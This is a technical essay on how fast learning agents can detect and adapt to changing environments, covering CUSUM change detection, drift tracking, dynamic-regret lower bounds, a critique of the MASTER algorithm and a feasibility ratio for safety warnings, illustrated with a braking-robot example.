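A better model or a faster computer shortens an agent's delay, but neither can remove it. Because sensors are noisy, an agent needs several readings to detect a change. Averaging the readings reduces the noise but makes the estimate lag when the measured quantity keeps changing. Computing a new policy also takes time, even when the agent knows exactly what has changed. Theorists have derived a minimum for each of these delays, but these minimums depend on assumptions, and some of the guarantees based on them are useless for any realistic length of operation.

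### Detecting a switch

Suppose the friction of the road suddenly drops from 0.80 to 0.75, and the braking robot gets one reading per second with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.05. A single reading of 0.75 proves little, because noise alone often produces one on an unchanged road. The standard way to add up such weak evidence is the CUSUM test (short for "cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page proposed for quality control in factories. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, describe it in a form that takes three steps per reading:

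1. Compute the score ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), where f₁(x) is the probability density of the reading x after the change and f₀(x) is its density before.
2. Add the score to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it falls below zero.
3. Raise the alarm if the total exceeds a threshold b.

For the robot, a reading of x scores 20 × (0.775 − x), so 0.80 scores −0.5 and 0.75 scores +0.5. The total keeps falling back to zero on the old road and climbs by an average of 0.5 per reading on the new one.

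A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. With b = ln N, the test runs for at least N readings on average before it raises a false alarm. The average score after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions, which serves here as the information gained per reading, I. For a drop of size δ in normal noise, I = δ²/(2σ²). The delay is therefore roughly

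delay ≈ ln N / I

No test can do much better than CUSUM. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, credits him with the first theory of the worst-case delay, in 1971. He showed that ln N / I is a lower bound on this delay for every detector as N becomes large, and that CUSUM reaches it. Lai later derived the same bound for a milder definition of delay, which averages over the readings before the change instead of assuming the least favourable ones. Moustakides proved that CUSUM has exactly the smallest worst-case delay for every N, provided the threshold is set to give one false alarm per N readings.

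At one false alarm per 10,000 readings, or about one every 2.8 hours, ln N is 9.2. Because the simple formula is exact only in the limit, the last column uses a standard refinement for normal noise, Siegmund's approximation, which comes to about (ln(N·I) − 1)/I:

| Drop in friction | Information per reading | Delay by the simple formula | Delay by the refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.125 | 74 readings | 49 readings |
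| 0.05 | 0.5 | 18 readings | 15 readings |
| 0.1 | 2 | 5 readings | 4 readings |

The simple formula overestimates the delay for small drops, but it correctly predicts how the delay grows with N. In Halme and Koivunen's simulation of a shift half as large as the noise, the delay rose linearly with the logarithm of N, with the slope of 1/I that the formula predicts. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore means the robot needs only about 4.6 more readings to detect a drop of 0.05. Halving the size of the drop adds far more readings, because each reading then provides only a quarter as much information.

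This is fairly good news for safety, because the most dangerous switches are the easiest to detect. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 provides 32 units of information per reading, so one reading is normally enough. Ojala found a root-mean-square error of 0.131 for the best standard friction estimate. If that error is treated as independent noise, detecting the same fall would take about two readings, and detecting a drop of 0.05 would take about 77 by the refined formula.

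The result assumes that the readings are independent and that both distributions are known in advance. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), Lai extended the lower bound to dependent readings whose average score converges to a constant. If the size of the drop is unknown, the detector has to test for many sizes at once, which makes it slower. The delay is longest when a change arrives while the running total is at zero, and changes at other times are often caught sooner.

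An average delay also leaves open how often the detector is much later than that. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) asks for a delay that the detector exceeds with a probability of at most δ_D, while the probability of any false alarm in T readings stays below δ_F. For large T, this delay is at least about

(ln T + ln(1/δ_F) + ln(1 − δ_F − δ_D)) / K

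where K is a relative of I that equals δ²/σ² for normal noise. With 10,000 readings, both probabilities at 1% and a drop of 0.05, the floor is about 14 readings. A safety case can use this version more easily, because it limits the probability of a late alarm.

The same arithmetic applies to language models. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) treats the moment a model's output stops being factual as a switch. Its 33 measurements per token together carry about 3.5 units of information, so at one false alarm per 100 tokens the shortest achievable delay is ln 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

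### Readings the agent doesn't get

The formulas measure delay in readings, and the readings that would reveal a change can take a long time to arrive. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* that a good learner soon settles on the best action and rarely tries the others. If one of the others changes, the learner has no data to show it. Their method, DAL, therefore makes the agent try a fixed set of actions at regular intervals, however poor those actions look.

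In decision processes with many states, the agent also has to reach the right state. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) sets aside some episodes for probing, in which the agent acts at random. Suppose one episode in 20 is for probing, the agent reaches a given state in half of those, and it has four actions to choose from. It then gets a reading of a particular action in that state once every 160 episodes on average, so 18 readings take an average of 2,880 episodes.

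Probing more often shortens this delay but reduces reward. On a real road it also reduces safety, because the agent probes by braking hard, which is dangerous if the road has become slippery.

### Following a drift

An agent doesn't have to declare a change before it responds. It can keep adjusting its estimate with every reading, which suits a drift better, since a drift has no single moment to detect. The simplest rule moves the estimate u a fixed fraction η of the way towards each new reading y:

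uₜ₊₁ = (1 − η)·uₜ + η·yₜ

The fraction η is the step size. Suppose the true value falls by r per reading, and let e be the amount by which the estimate exceeds it. Each update shrinks the old error to (1 − η)e, and the fall in the true value adds r. The average error stops growing when e = (1 − η)e + r, which gives

lag error = r/η

Noise has its own balance. Each update multiplies the variance v of the estimate by (1 − η)² and adds η²σ² from the new reading, so it settles where v = (1 − η)²v + η²σ², which gives

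noise variance = σ²η/(2 − η)

A large step size reduces the lag and a small one reduces the noise. For the rain in the braking example, with r = 0.02 and σ = 0.05, the table shows both errors. The combined error is the square root of the squared lag error plus the noise variance. The last column ignores noise and counts the readings until the estimate is safe again after a sudden fall from 0.8 to 0.4:

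| Step size | Lag error | Noise error | Combined error | Recovery from the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.011 | 0.200 | 14 readings |
| 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.021 | 0.070 | 4 readings |
| 0.66 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.046 | 2 readings |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.054 | 1 reading |

The best step size is about 0.66, and no step size brings the combined error below 0.046. The robot in the constructed example has a lag of 6 seconds, so it behaves like one with a step size of 1/6 and smooths far too much for rain that changes this quickly.

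Even at the best setting, the robot's estimate is sometimes unsafe. When friction reaches 0.4, the robot can tolerate an error of 0.10, and its estimate is off by more than that about 2% of the time. If the noise is 0.131 instead of 0.05, the best step size falls to about 0.39, the combined error rises to 0.082, and the estimate is unsafe about 22% of the time.

A cleverer rule could estimate the slope of the drift and correct for the lag, but the slope is itself hard to estimate from a few noisy readings. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, asks how well any rule could do. For a single quantity observed in normal noise, the worst-case squared error per reading is at least a constant times

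(σ²)^(2/3) × (average squared change per reading)^(1/3)

and the simple smoothing rule achieves the same scaling if its step size is well chosen. Even an estimator that could see all the future readings could not beat it.

This result is only about scaling. The constant in the proof is 1/4096, so the bound doesn't rule out errors far smaller than those in the table. It also covers only moderate drifts, up to about 0.009 per reading when the noise is 0.05, so it doesn't apply to the rain, where the drift is more than twice as fast.

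Khodadadian's analysis also covers a practical complication, noise that persists from one reading to the next. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.5, the unavoidable squared error roughly doubles, and at 0.9 it grows about sevenfold. This limits what the robot gains from reading its sensor ten times as often.

The second concerns agents that learn long-run values instead of measuring a quantity directly. These agents update their estimates of future reward partly from their own earlier estimates, so each update moves them only part of the way to the true value. In the simplest case, the lag error grows from r/η to r/(ηκ), where κ is 1 minus the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate trails the true value by 100 updates even at a step size of 1.

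The best step size depends on the drift and the noise, which the agent usually doesn't know. Khodadadian therefore runs several trackers with step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and gives more weight to those that have predicted well. This requires an extra unbiased reading of the target at each step. If friction lies between 0 and 1, the method is guaranteed to add at most 0.0005 to the squared error per reading over 10,000 readings, about a quarter of the smallest squared error in the table. Over 100 readings the limit is 0.04, almost twenty times that error, so the guarantee is useful for a long drive but not for a 20-second shower.

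### The same limit for learning by gradient descent

Most modern agents learn by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error on recent data. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, derived a matching result for it. Up to a constant factor, the expected squared distance between the parameters and their best current values is at most

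(1 − mη)ᵗ × (initial squared distance) + ησ²/m + (Δ/(mη))²

Here Δ is how far the best parameters move per step, σ² is the variance of the gradient, and m measures how sharply the error curves around its minimum. The first term is what remains of an old mistake, for example after a switch, and it shrinks with every step. The other two are noise and drift, and no step size makes both small. The best compromise is

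η = (2Δ²/(mσ²))^(1/3)

unless this exceeds a ceiling that keeps the method stable. If the error is half the squared distance between an estimate and a reading, gradient descent is the same as the smoothing rule, and the formula without its ceiling gives 0.68 for the braking robot, close to the exact 0.66.

Cutler and colleagues also found a faster way to reach the floor when drift is slow compared with noise. The learner starts with a large step size and reduces it in stages to the best long-run value. This helps after a switch only if something resets the step size to its large starting value.

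The proof assumes that the error has a single minimum and curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount, which is not true of a neural network's error. The trade-off probably carries over to neural networks, but the formula for the step size may not. Momentum, which carries earlier gradients forward, speeds up training on fixed problems, but *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (2026) proves that it can be the wrong choice when the target moves.

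### Why eight times faster means twice the loss

The theory of reinforcement learning measures the cost of delay as dynamic regret, the total reward lost against a comparator that uses the best policy for each moment. A short argument shows how this loss depends on the speed of change. Suppose the agent learns from its last W steps and forgets everything older. Let v be the variation per step, that is, the variation budget divided by the number of steps. Data that are up to W steps old can mislead the agent by about W·v, and W noisy readings leave a random error of about 1/√W, in units of the noise in one reading. The average loss per step is then about

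W·v + 1/√W

This is smallest when W = (2v)^(−2/3), where it equals about 1.9 × v^(1/3):

| Variation per step | Best window | Average loss per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 6,300 steps | 0.019 |
| 0.000008 | 1,575 steps | 0.038 |
| 0.001 | 63 steps | 0.19 |

When the context changes eight times as fast, the best window shrinks to a quarter of its length and the loss doubles. Over T steps with a total variation V, the loss is about V^(1/3)·T^(2/3). The braking robot's error follows much the same law. If the rain set in one-eighth as fast, the robot's smallest combined error would fall from 0.046 to 0.021.

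The argument appears in many settings. *ATLAS* (2026) uses it for a system that trains language models, and Lee and colleagues use it for the part of their agent that forecasts the environment. Chen and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for an idealised model of web agents that reuse learned skills, but their agent must know the variation budget in advance to choose its window.

The exponent of one third depends on how quickly the agent learns from a batch of data. *Nonparametric Learning and Earning with One-Point Feedback under Nonstationarity* (2026) divides time into batches and adds the loss from learning within each batch to the loss from change during it. If the learning loss in a batch of length W grows like √W, the average loss is proportional to v^(1/3). If the agent learns more slowly, so that the learning loss grows like W^(3/4), the average loss is proportional to v^(1/5).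 The context must then change 32 times more slowly to halve the loss.

Better feedback raises the exponent from 1/3 to 1/2, which makes the loss much smaller when changes are small. In Wang and colleagues' analysis of exploration, the loss per round is C₁ξ/λ + C₂λ, where ξ is how far the best policy has moved and λ is how strongly the agent randomises its actions. The best λ is proportional to √ξ, and so is the resulting loss. The exponent is higher because the learner in the basic version of their model receives exact gradients and has no noise to average away.

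The window argument shows only what one kind of agent can achieve. In 2014, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi proved that no agent can improve on the scaling. Their setting is the bandit problem, the repeated choice among K options described earlier. They imagined an opponent that divides time into batches and secretly makes one option slightly better in each. If the advantage is about √(K/W) in a batch of W steps, the agent can't reliably find the better option before the batch ends, so it loses about that much at every step. Choosing W to use up the whole variation budget gives a loss of at least a constant times

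(K·V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

Mao and colleagues extended this in 2021 to decision processes with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. Their lower bound is proportional to (S·A·V)^(1/3)·H^(2/3)·T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps. An agent with eight times as many state-action pairs therefore faces twice the unavoidable loss.

The loss grows at a different rate when the context switches. With L switches in T steps, each stretch between switches lasts about T/L steps, and the agent loses about √(T/L) while learning in each one, for a total of about √(L·T). The loss doubles when switches become four times as frequent. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, give both this rate and the cube-root rate as the best possible in most settings. The work on DARLING gives the first lower bound for decision processes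 with switches, √(S·A·H³·L·T), where T counts episodes instead of steps.

These are worst-case results about lost reward, so a particular agent in a particular environment may do much better. None of the bounds limits how many violations occur along the way.

### The time it takes to compute a new policy

Once an agent has the data it needs, it still has to turn them into a new policy. Lee and colleagues split their agent's regret into two parts, one from errors in forecasting the environment and one from stopping training before the policy is optimal. Training for longer between interactions doesn't reduce the first part or increase the second.

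The second part falls quickly at first. To bring the policy within a tolerance ε of the best one for the forecast environment, the agent needs a training time of about

(1/(ητ)) × ln(C/ε)

where η is the learning rate, τ sets how strongly the method favours random actions, C is a constant, and one policy update takes one second. Each halving of ε costs the same additional time, about 7 seconds if ητ is 0.1.

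The best training time depends on how the variation budget grows with the interval between interactions. If it grows in proportion, the optimum is

1 + ln(k_agent/k_env) / ln(1/(1 − ητ))

where k_env rises with the speed of the environment and k_agent describes the learner. Suppose ητ is 0.1 and k_agent is 100 times k_env. The agent should then train for about 45 seconds at a time. If the environment changes eight times as fast, it should train for only 25. Every doubling of the speed takes the same 6.6 seconds off. In an experiment on a simulated robot, Lee and colleagues tried five training times, from 1 to 5 units, and a time of about 4 earned the most reward, so both shorter and longer training did worse.

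One case of the theorem shows why it should be applied to safety with care. If the budget doesn't depend on the interval, which is true of a steady drift in one direction, the best training time is the entire period. For the braking robot, that would mean training for all 20 seconds in which the road gets slippery. This happens because the regret adds up losses per episode, so an agent that interacts less often has fewer losses to count. Lee and colleagues leave a fairer measure for agents with different numbers of episodes to future work. For safety, losses have to be counted over clock time, including those from the old policy while the new one is in training.

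Computing can be slow even with perfect information. Peng and Papadimitriou proved in 2024 that after a change to the reward or transition probabilities of a single action in a single state, updating the values of a decision process can take almost as many steps as there are states. No update method can therefore be fast in every case for large problems. The proof relies on the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that, roughly speaking, the hardest logical puzzles can't be solved much faster than by trying every combination. Updating after a new action is added is considerably easier than updating after an existing one changes.

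This is again a worst case. The braking robot can recompute its gap from a new friction value almost instantly, because one formula covers every situation. A robot with a learned policy and no such formula is closer to the worst case, and it normally makes only an approximate update. Gerogiannis and colleagues take the result as a reason to prefer agents that discard what they have learned and start again after a change, since adjusting the old solution may take no less computation.

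### Guarantees that are empty in practice

Theorists call a method order-optimal if its loss grows at the best possible rate, ignoring constants and logarithms. The most prominent example for changing environments is MASTER, which Wei and Luo published in 2021. It can wrap around many existing learners, and Wei and Luo designed it to reach the optimal rates for both drifts and switches without prior information about how much the environment would change.

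MASTER runs copies of a learner on schedules of different lengths, and each copy makes optimistic predictions of its reward. One test checks for rewards well above the predictions, which suggest the environment has improved, and another checks for rewards well below them. If either difference exceeds a threshold, MASTER restarts from scratch.

Gerogiannis and colleagues noticed that the thresholds are too high to cross. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither difference can exceed 1. With T the planned number of steps, the threshold of the first test is at least

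54 × (log₂T + 1) × ln T / √T

This is about 35 for 100,000 steps and drops to 1 only at 1.24 billion steps, or 39 years at one step per second. They state this limit for both tests. The second has a factor of 18 instead of 54, so by the same arithmetic it could respond from about 80 million steps, or two and a half years. These figures assume the most favourable conditions. For the simplest bandit problem, with two options, Gerogiannis and colleagues put the minimum at 143 billion steps.

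MASTER's bound on regret has the same weakness. Even an agent that earns nothing loses at most 1 per step, or T over T steps, so a bound above T is worthless. MASTER's bound stays above T until about 4 × 10¹⁴ steps. At 100,000 steps, it is more than 2,600 times the greatest possible loss.

The experiments matched the theory. In 4,000 runs of 100,000 steps on a bandit with five options, MASTER never declared a change, whether there were 10 changes or more than 3,000. It performed much like an algorithm that restarts at random. When there were 10 changes of moderate size (between 0.1 and 0.4), a method with a proper change detector declared 8.3 on average.

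When the researchers made the changes hard to detect, that method also did poorly, flagging an average of only 1.2 out of 10, because small changes take many readings to detect. By the detection formula, if an option's chance of paying off rises from 30% to 33%, each reading of it provides about 0.002 units of information, so detection takes thousands of readings of that one option. With 10 changes in 100,000 steps, the agent had only about 9,000 steps between changes to divide among all five options.

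In the later paper on DARLING, Gerogiannis and colleagues found that MASTER's tests need at least about 10¹⁹ episodes to respond in decision processes with a finite table of states and actions. They also found an error in the proof of MASTER's regret bound. MASTER randomly chooses which copies to run, and the proof conditions on an event that changes the probabilities of those choices but keeps using the original probabilities. They see no way to repair the proof. The bound might still be true, but neither it nor the results that depend on it now have a valid proof. One such result is a theorem in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whose proof starts from the bound.

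DAL and DARLING replace MASTER's tests with detectors that look directly for a shift in the average reading. Their delay grows only with the logarithm of the running time, as in the classical theory. DAL beat earlier methods in nine kinds of bandit problem. DARLING earned the most reward in ten simulated environments over 50,000 episodes, with up to 659 changes on average. Neither method needs to know the number or timing of the changes, but both guarantees assume that changes are large enough to detect and far enough apart. DARLING's guarantee also assumes that random actions reach every state often enough. Almost all of DARLING's experiments violated the assumptions behind its guarantee, so although the good results are evidence that the method works, they don't support the guarantee itself.

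DARLING's guarantee also takes effect only over very long periods. For a problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the probing rate set by its theorem is one episode in about 2,600 until the first restart, or 19 in a run of 50,000 episodes. Each combination of state, action and step then gets half a reading on average over the run, which is far too little to detect most changes. Collecting even 18 readings of each would take about a billion episodes. At this probing rate, much of the reward DARLING earned in the experiments probably came from the learner inside it rather than from detecting changes.

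## Comparing the speed required with the speed available

Two of Tomashevskiy's 2026 papers compute the feasibility ratio (the required speed divided by the achievable speed) while the agent is running and treat any value above 1 as a warning. The ratio is unreliable if it relies on a poor forecast or on an achievable speed measured under other conditions, but it looks just as precise as a sound one.

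### Computing the ratio

In the paper on adjustment speed, Tomashevskiy repeats five steps at every decision:

1. Estimate the present context, κ̂(t), by running the learned encoder on a window of recent states and actions.
2. Forecast the context. A second network takes the most recent estimates and predicts κ̂(t + Δ), where Δ is always ten updates of the estimate.
3. Take the distance between the two as the demand, A = ‖κ̂(t + Δ) − κ̂(t)‖₂.
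4. Divide by the capacity C to get the ratio, ρ = A/(C + ε), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
5. If ρ is above 1, treat the coming change as too fast for ordinary adaptation.

Because Δ never changes, the distance A can stand in for a speed. Dividing both A and C by Δ would leave their ratio the same.

The paper on adaptive safety constraints writes the demand as a speed from the start. With D for the distance between two contexts and H for the forecast horizon, Tomashevskiy defines

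required speed = D(κ̂(t + H), κ̂(t)) / H

ρ = required speed / (achievable speed + ε)

The papers also get their numbers in different ways:

| | Adjustment-speed paper | Adaptive-constraints paper |
|---|---|---|
| Present context | Learned encoder | Simulator's own record of traffic density, driver aggressiveness and sensor noise |
| Forecast | Neural network | Most likely sequence, from counts of past transitions and a built-in preference for no change |
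| Capacity | Quantile of the shifts from which the agent recovered in training | Largest recent shift from which the system recovered without its fallback, or a cautious default |

Both capacity rules are based only on successful recoveries, a flaw described earlier. The agent also reads the context from the simulator, which makes the problem easier than it would be on a road, where the agent would need time to work out what has changed.

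Lee and colleagues forecast something more concrete, a parameter that the agent observes with some noise and that they assume fully describes how the environment has changed. They predict its next value from the last few observations. For the braking robot, that parameter would be friction, so the required speed would be measured as the change in friction per second.

### The ratio for the braking robot

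Suppose the robot uses the smoothing rule from the previous section, with step size η and the same noise of 0.05. The rain requires a speed of 0.02 per second. Because the lag error is the drift divided by η and the tolerated error is 0.25μ, the fastest drift the robot can follow is

achievable speed = η × (0.25μ − allowance for noise)

When μ is 0.4, the tolerated error is 0.10. With η = 0.2 and no allowance for noise, the achievable speed is 0.02 per second, and the ratio of required to achievable speed is exactly 1.0. But noise gives this estimate a standard deviation of 0.017. Reserving two standard deviations for noise leaves 0.067 of the tolerated error for lag, so the achievable speed falls to 0.013 per second and the ratio rises to 1.5.

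| True μ | η = 0.2, noise ignored | η = 0.2, noise reserved | η = 0.5, noise reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

With η = 0.5, the robot can only just keep up at μ = 0.4. Changing the step size would help little, since no step size brings the ratio below about 0.94. The step size of 0.66, which gave the smallest combined error in the previous section, has a ratio of 1.02 because it lets in more noise than this safety limit allows.

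On an even worse road, with μ = 0.3, the same robot in the same rain has a ratio of 2.3. The ratio has changed only because the margin has shrunk, and noise now uses up most of it. Below μ = 0.23, noise uses up the whole margin and the achievable speed is zero.

An agent's capacity therefore depends on its situation and can't be given as a single number. The achievable speed of 0.021 per second holds for this step size, sensor and gap rule, and a friction of μ = 0.4. It also depends on how often the robot is allowed to be wrong. With two standard deviations reserved, the estimate is still unsafe about 2.3% of the time at a ratio of 1. Reducing that to 0.1% would require reserving 3.09 standard deviations, which would raise the robot's ratio at μ = 0.4 from 0.95 to 3.7.

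For a steady drift, the ratio also equals the agent's lag divided by the lag it can tolerate. The robot in the original example had a lag of 6 seconds and no noise, so its ratio was 0.6 at μ = 0.8, 1 at μ = 0.48 and 1.2 at μ = 0.4. Its gap became too short at μ = 0.48, the point where the ratio reached 1.

All these figures use the true friction, which the robot can only estimate. With η = 0.5, its estimate in the rain is 0.04 too high on average. The true ratio passes 1 when μ falls to 0.39, but the robot's estimate doesn't fall to 0.39 until μ is 0.35 and the true ratio is 1.3. The lag therefore also delays the warning by two seconds.

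A forecast can make up for this if the robot also uses it to calculate the capacity. With an accurate forecast five seconds ahead, the robot would warn when its estimate was 0.49, three seconds before the true ratio passed 1. Tomashevskiy's two methods use the forecast only for the demand, which they divide by a capacity that doesn't depend on the future context.

### Switches that no forecast contains

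A forecaster can extrapolate from rain that has already started, but has nothing to extrapolate from when there is a patch of ice around the corner. In *ε-WM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a model that predicts a robot's motion after sudden changes such as a failed joint. They note that the model's observations can't reveal a change that takes effect after them. When such a change fell within the 40 steps being predicted, their model's error was still at least 15.6% lower than each of ten other models'. But none of the models had advance information about the change, so this result isn't evidence that better forecasting would help with such changes.

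When switches come at random, the result depends on the kind of forecast. Suppose two contexts are a distance of 1 apart, and the context has a 5% chance of switching at each step. The chance of at least one switch in the next ten steps is then 40%.

- A forecaster that picks the most likely sequence predicts no change, because staying is more likely than switching at every step. The demand is 0 right up to the switch, and so is the ratio.
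- A forecaster that minimises squared error predicts a weighted average of the two contexts. The demand is 0.33 at every moment, whether the next switch is one step away or a hundred.

The paper on adaptive safety constraints uses the first kind of forecast. The forecaster in the paper on adjustment speed is probably closer to the second, because it learns by reducing the distance between the forecast and the later estimate. In that paper's main experiment, the context switched with probability 0.5 at each step, so the present context is almost no help in predicting the context ten steps later. The demand would then mainly reflect how unusual the present context is.

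In a log, this problem appears as violations that start right after a switch, with no earlier rise in the ratio. Reporting both the chance of a switch within the horizon and the ratio it would produce is more useful here. If the capacity in the example is 0.5, the agent faces a 40% chance of a change with a ratio of 2, which a forecast ratio of 0 or 0.65 would not show.

### Errors in the forecast

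Even a drift is hard to forecast from noisy data. When the robot estimates the slope from five readings, a ratio of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.75, and with ten readings it is still 0.26.

A brief disturbance can also look like the start of a lasting change. Zhang and colleagues therefore apply two corrections to their model's predictions, one that shrinks by a fifth at each step and one that doesn't fade. In simulation, removing the fading correction raised the error one step ahead by 5–61% but barely affected the error 40 steps ahead. Removing the lasting correction raised the error 40 steps ahead by 10–38%. An encoder with a single window has to compromise between brief and lasting changes, so one bump in the road may produce a large demand that soon vanishes.

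In the paper on proactive constraints, Tomashevskiy forecasts a region of plausible contexts instead of a single point. The network predicts a mean and a spread for the context in each future episode. After each episode, the method records how far the actual context was from the predicted mean, relative to the predicted spread. It then makes the region just large enough to have contained a chosen share of recent contexts, such as 95%. This technique is called conformal calibration.

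When the context changed often, the collision rate was 2.74% for constraints based on the present context alone, 2.03% with a forecast added and 0.21% with the calibrated region as well. Knowing how wrong the forecast might be seems to have helped far more than the forecast itself. Tomashevskiy gives no figures for the accuracy of the forecasts or for how often the region contained the true context, and leaves both to future work. The method also sets the size of the region from forecast errors one episode ahead but uses it for ten or more episodes ahead, so it depends on the network's estimate of how quickly its uncertainty grows.

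The accompanying guarantee also weakens as the number of steps grows. Under it, the car keeps its safety margin for n steps with probability at least 1 − α − nq, where α is the chance that the true context lies outside the region and q is the chance of a wrong clearance prediction at any one step. If α is 5%, the lower bound for ten steps is 85% when q is 1% and 45% when q is 5%.

The same idea works for the feasibility ratio. Suppose ten readings give a slope of exactly 0.02 and the robot adds two standard errors. The demand is then 0.031 per second and the ratio is about 1.5, so the robot would warn even though its best estimate of the ratio is 0.95.

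Comparing each forecast with the context that later arrives measures forecast error. The program in the paper on adjustment speed logs this difference, but Tomashevskiy publishes no values. A small average error would prove little if the context seldom changes, because always forecasting "no change" would also do well. The fair test is to compare the forecaster with that rule in the periods when the context changes.

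### Demand and capacity that don't match

A mismatch in units is the easiest fault to overlook because the ratio still comes out as a plain number. In the paper on adaptive safety constraints, Tomashevskiy divides the forecast shift by the horizon to get the required speed, but describes the capacity as the largest recent shift from which the system recovered, and mentions no division by time. If the program works as described and the horizon is ten steps, a forecast shift equal to that capacity gives a ratio of 0.1 when it should give 1. The warning would come only for shifts more than ten times as large. A symptom of this fault is a ratio that rarely gets near 1, even before violations. A simple check is to change the unit of time, since a correct ratio is the same in seconds or minutes.

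The paper on adjustment speed expresses demand and capacity in the same units but measures them over different periods. Demand covers ten updates, while capacity is based on the average violation rate over the 1,000 steps after a shift. If the tolerated average were 1%, an agent could commit ten violations in the first ten steps and still count as having recovered. A ratio of demand to capacity below 1 would therefore not guarantee safety during the change.

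A straight-line distance also causes a mismatch because it ignores the direction of a change. The robot would get as many warnings about improving conditions as about worsening ones, though these false alarms are easy to find by sorting the warnings by direction. Ignoring direction can also overstate the robot's capacity, which is harder to notice and more dangerous. When friction suddenly rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the robot gets through without a violation, and both capacity rules would count this as recovery from a large shift. The capacity would then cover an equally large fall in friction, which the robot has never survived. Measuring demand and capacity by their effect on the safety cost, and keeping the sign, removes both problems.

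Finally, the capacity may have been measured in milder conditions. With η = 0.5, the robot can follow a drift of 0.071 per second at μ = 0.8. If its designers measure this on a dry road and store it as a fixed capacity, the calculated ratio will be 0.28 throughout the rain, including at μ = 0.3, where it should be 2.3. The typical sign of this error is violations at low ratios that cluster in particular contexts. Tomashevskiy's use of recent recoveries helps only as long as coming conditions resemble recent ones.

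### Delays outside the calculation

The calculation for the robot assumed that readings arrive instantly and that the gap widens at once. A delay of d seconds adds 0.02 × d to the error, and the achievable speed becomes

(0.25μ − allowance for noise) / (1/η + d)

At μ = 0.4 and η = 0.5, a total delay of one second raises the ratio from 0.95 to 1.4. A delay of 0.12 seconds is enough to raise it above 1, and processing a sensor reading and applying the brakes could easily take longer.

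To measure the effect of late feedback, Zhang and colleagues added a delay of four steps, or 0.2 seconds, to the error signals that correct their model. In simulation, the average prediction error rose by 8.1–58.8%. On recordings of real flights by a small aircraft with engine or control failures, the error in predicting one step ahead rose by 964%. The model still received up-to-date observations, so a delayed sensor could do additional harm.

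If violations happen at ratios a little below 1 even though the agent's estimate looks accurate in the log, the calculation may be leaving out some delays. The log may pair each reading with the time the sensor took it instead of the time the agent's action took effect, which is the one that matters. Time spent training a new policy also counts as delay.

### Choosing the warning threshold

A ratio of 1 is a natural reference point but not always the best place to warn. If a false alarm costs F and a missed violation costs M, a warning pays when the probability of a violation is above F/(F + M). To use this rule, a tester needs to know how often violations follow each level of the ratio. Suppose 1,000 recorded changes gave these invented results:

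| Ratio | Changes | Followed by a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 300 | 9 | 3% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Above 1.5 | 50 | 40 | 80% |

Let a false alarm cost 1 unit, perhaps a minute of slow driving, and suppose that a timely warning always prevents the violation. The last three columns give the total cost for three possible costs of a missed violation:

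| Warn above | False alarms | Missed violations | Miss costs 5 | Miss costs 20 | Miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 496 | 2 | 506 | 536 | **696** |
| 0.8 | 205 | 11 | 260 | **425** | 1,305 |
| 1 | 70 | 26 | **200** | 590 | 2,670 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 66 | 340 | 1,330 | 6,610 |

The best threshold is 1 if the penalty for a miss is 5, 0.8 if it is 20 and 0.5 if it is 100. A delivery robot in an empty warehouse and a car near a school should therefore use different thresholds, even if they adapt equally fast.

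In reality, the response to a warning sometimes fails and sometimes causes trouble of its own. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a rule for this. Let r be the share of would-be failures that an intervention rescues and d the share of would-be successes that it spoils. With a probability of failure p, intervening saves p × r and ruins (1 − p) × d, so it helps only when

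p > d/(r + d)

If emergency braking rescues 60% of dangerous situations (r) and turns 10% of safe ones into accidents (d), it should be used only when the probability of failure is above 14%. In the invented data, that means a ratio above 1. The paper recommends estimating r and d in a pilot of 50–100 tasks, with the intervention on and off. A pilot of that size can expose a bad intervention but can't precisely measure a rare side effect. For example, if an intervention spoils 2 of 100 tasks that would have succeeded, the 95% interval for d runs from 0.2% to 7%. With r at 60%, the threshold could then be anywhere from 0.4% to about 10%.

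*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it is worthwhile for simulated robot arms to stop and start again after an alarm. One monitor raised the alarm when the arm had made no progress for a while. It stopped failing attempts an average of 87 steps before the time limit, but each reset was assumed to count as 970 steps. The monitor would have been worth using only if it interrupted at most 1.01% of successful attempts, and it interrupted 7.25%. Every failure in these tests was a timeout, so a missed alarm wasted only time. If a miss meant a collision, many more false alarms would be worth accepting.

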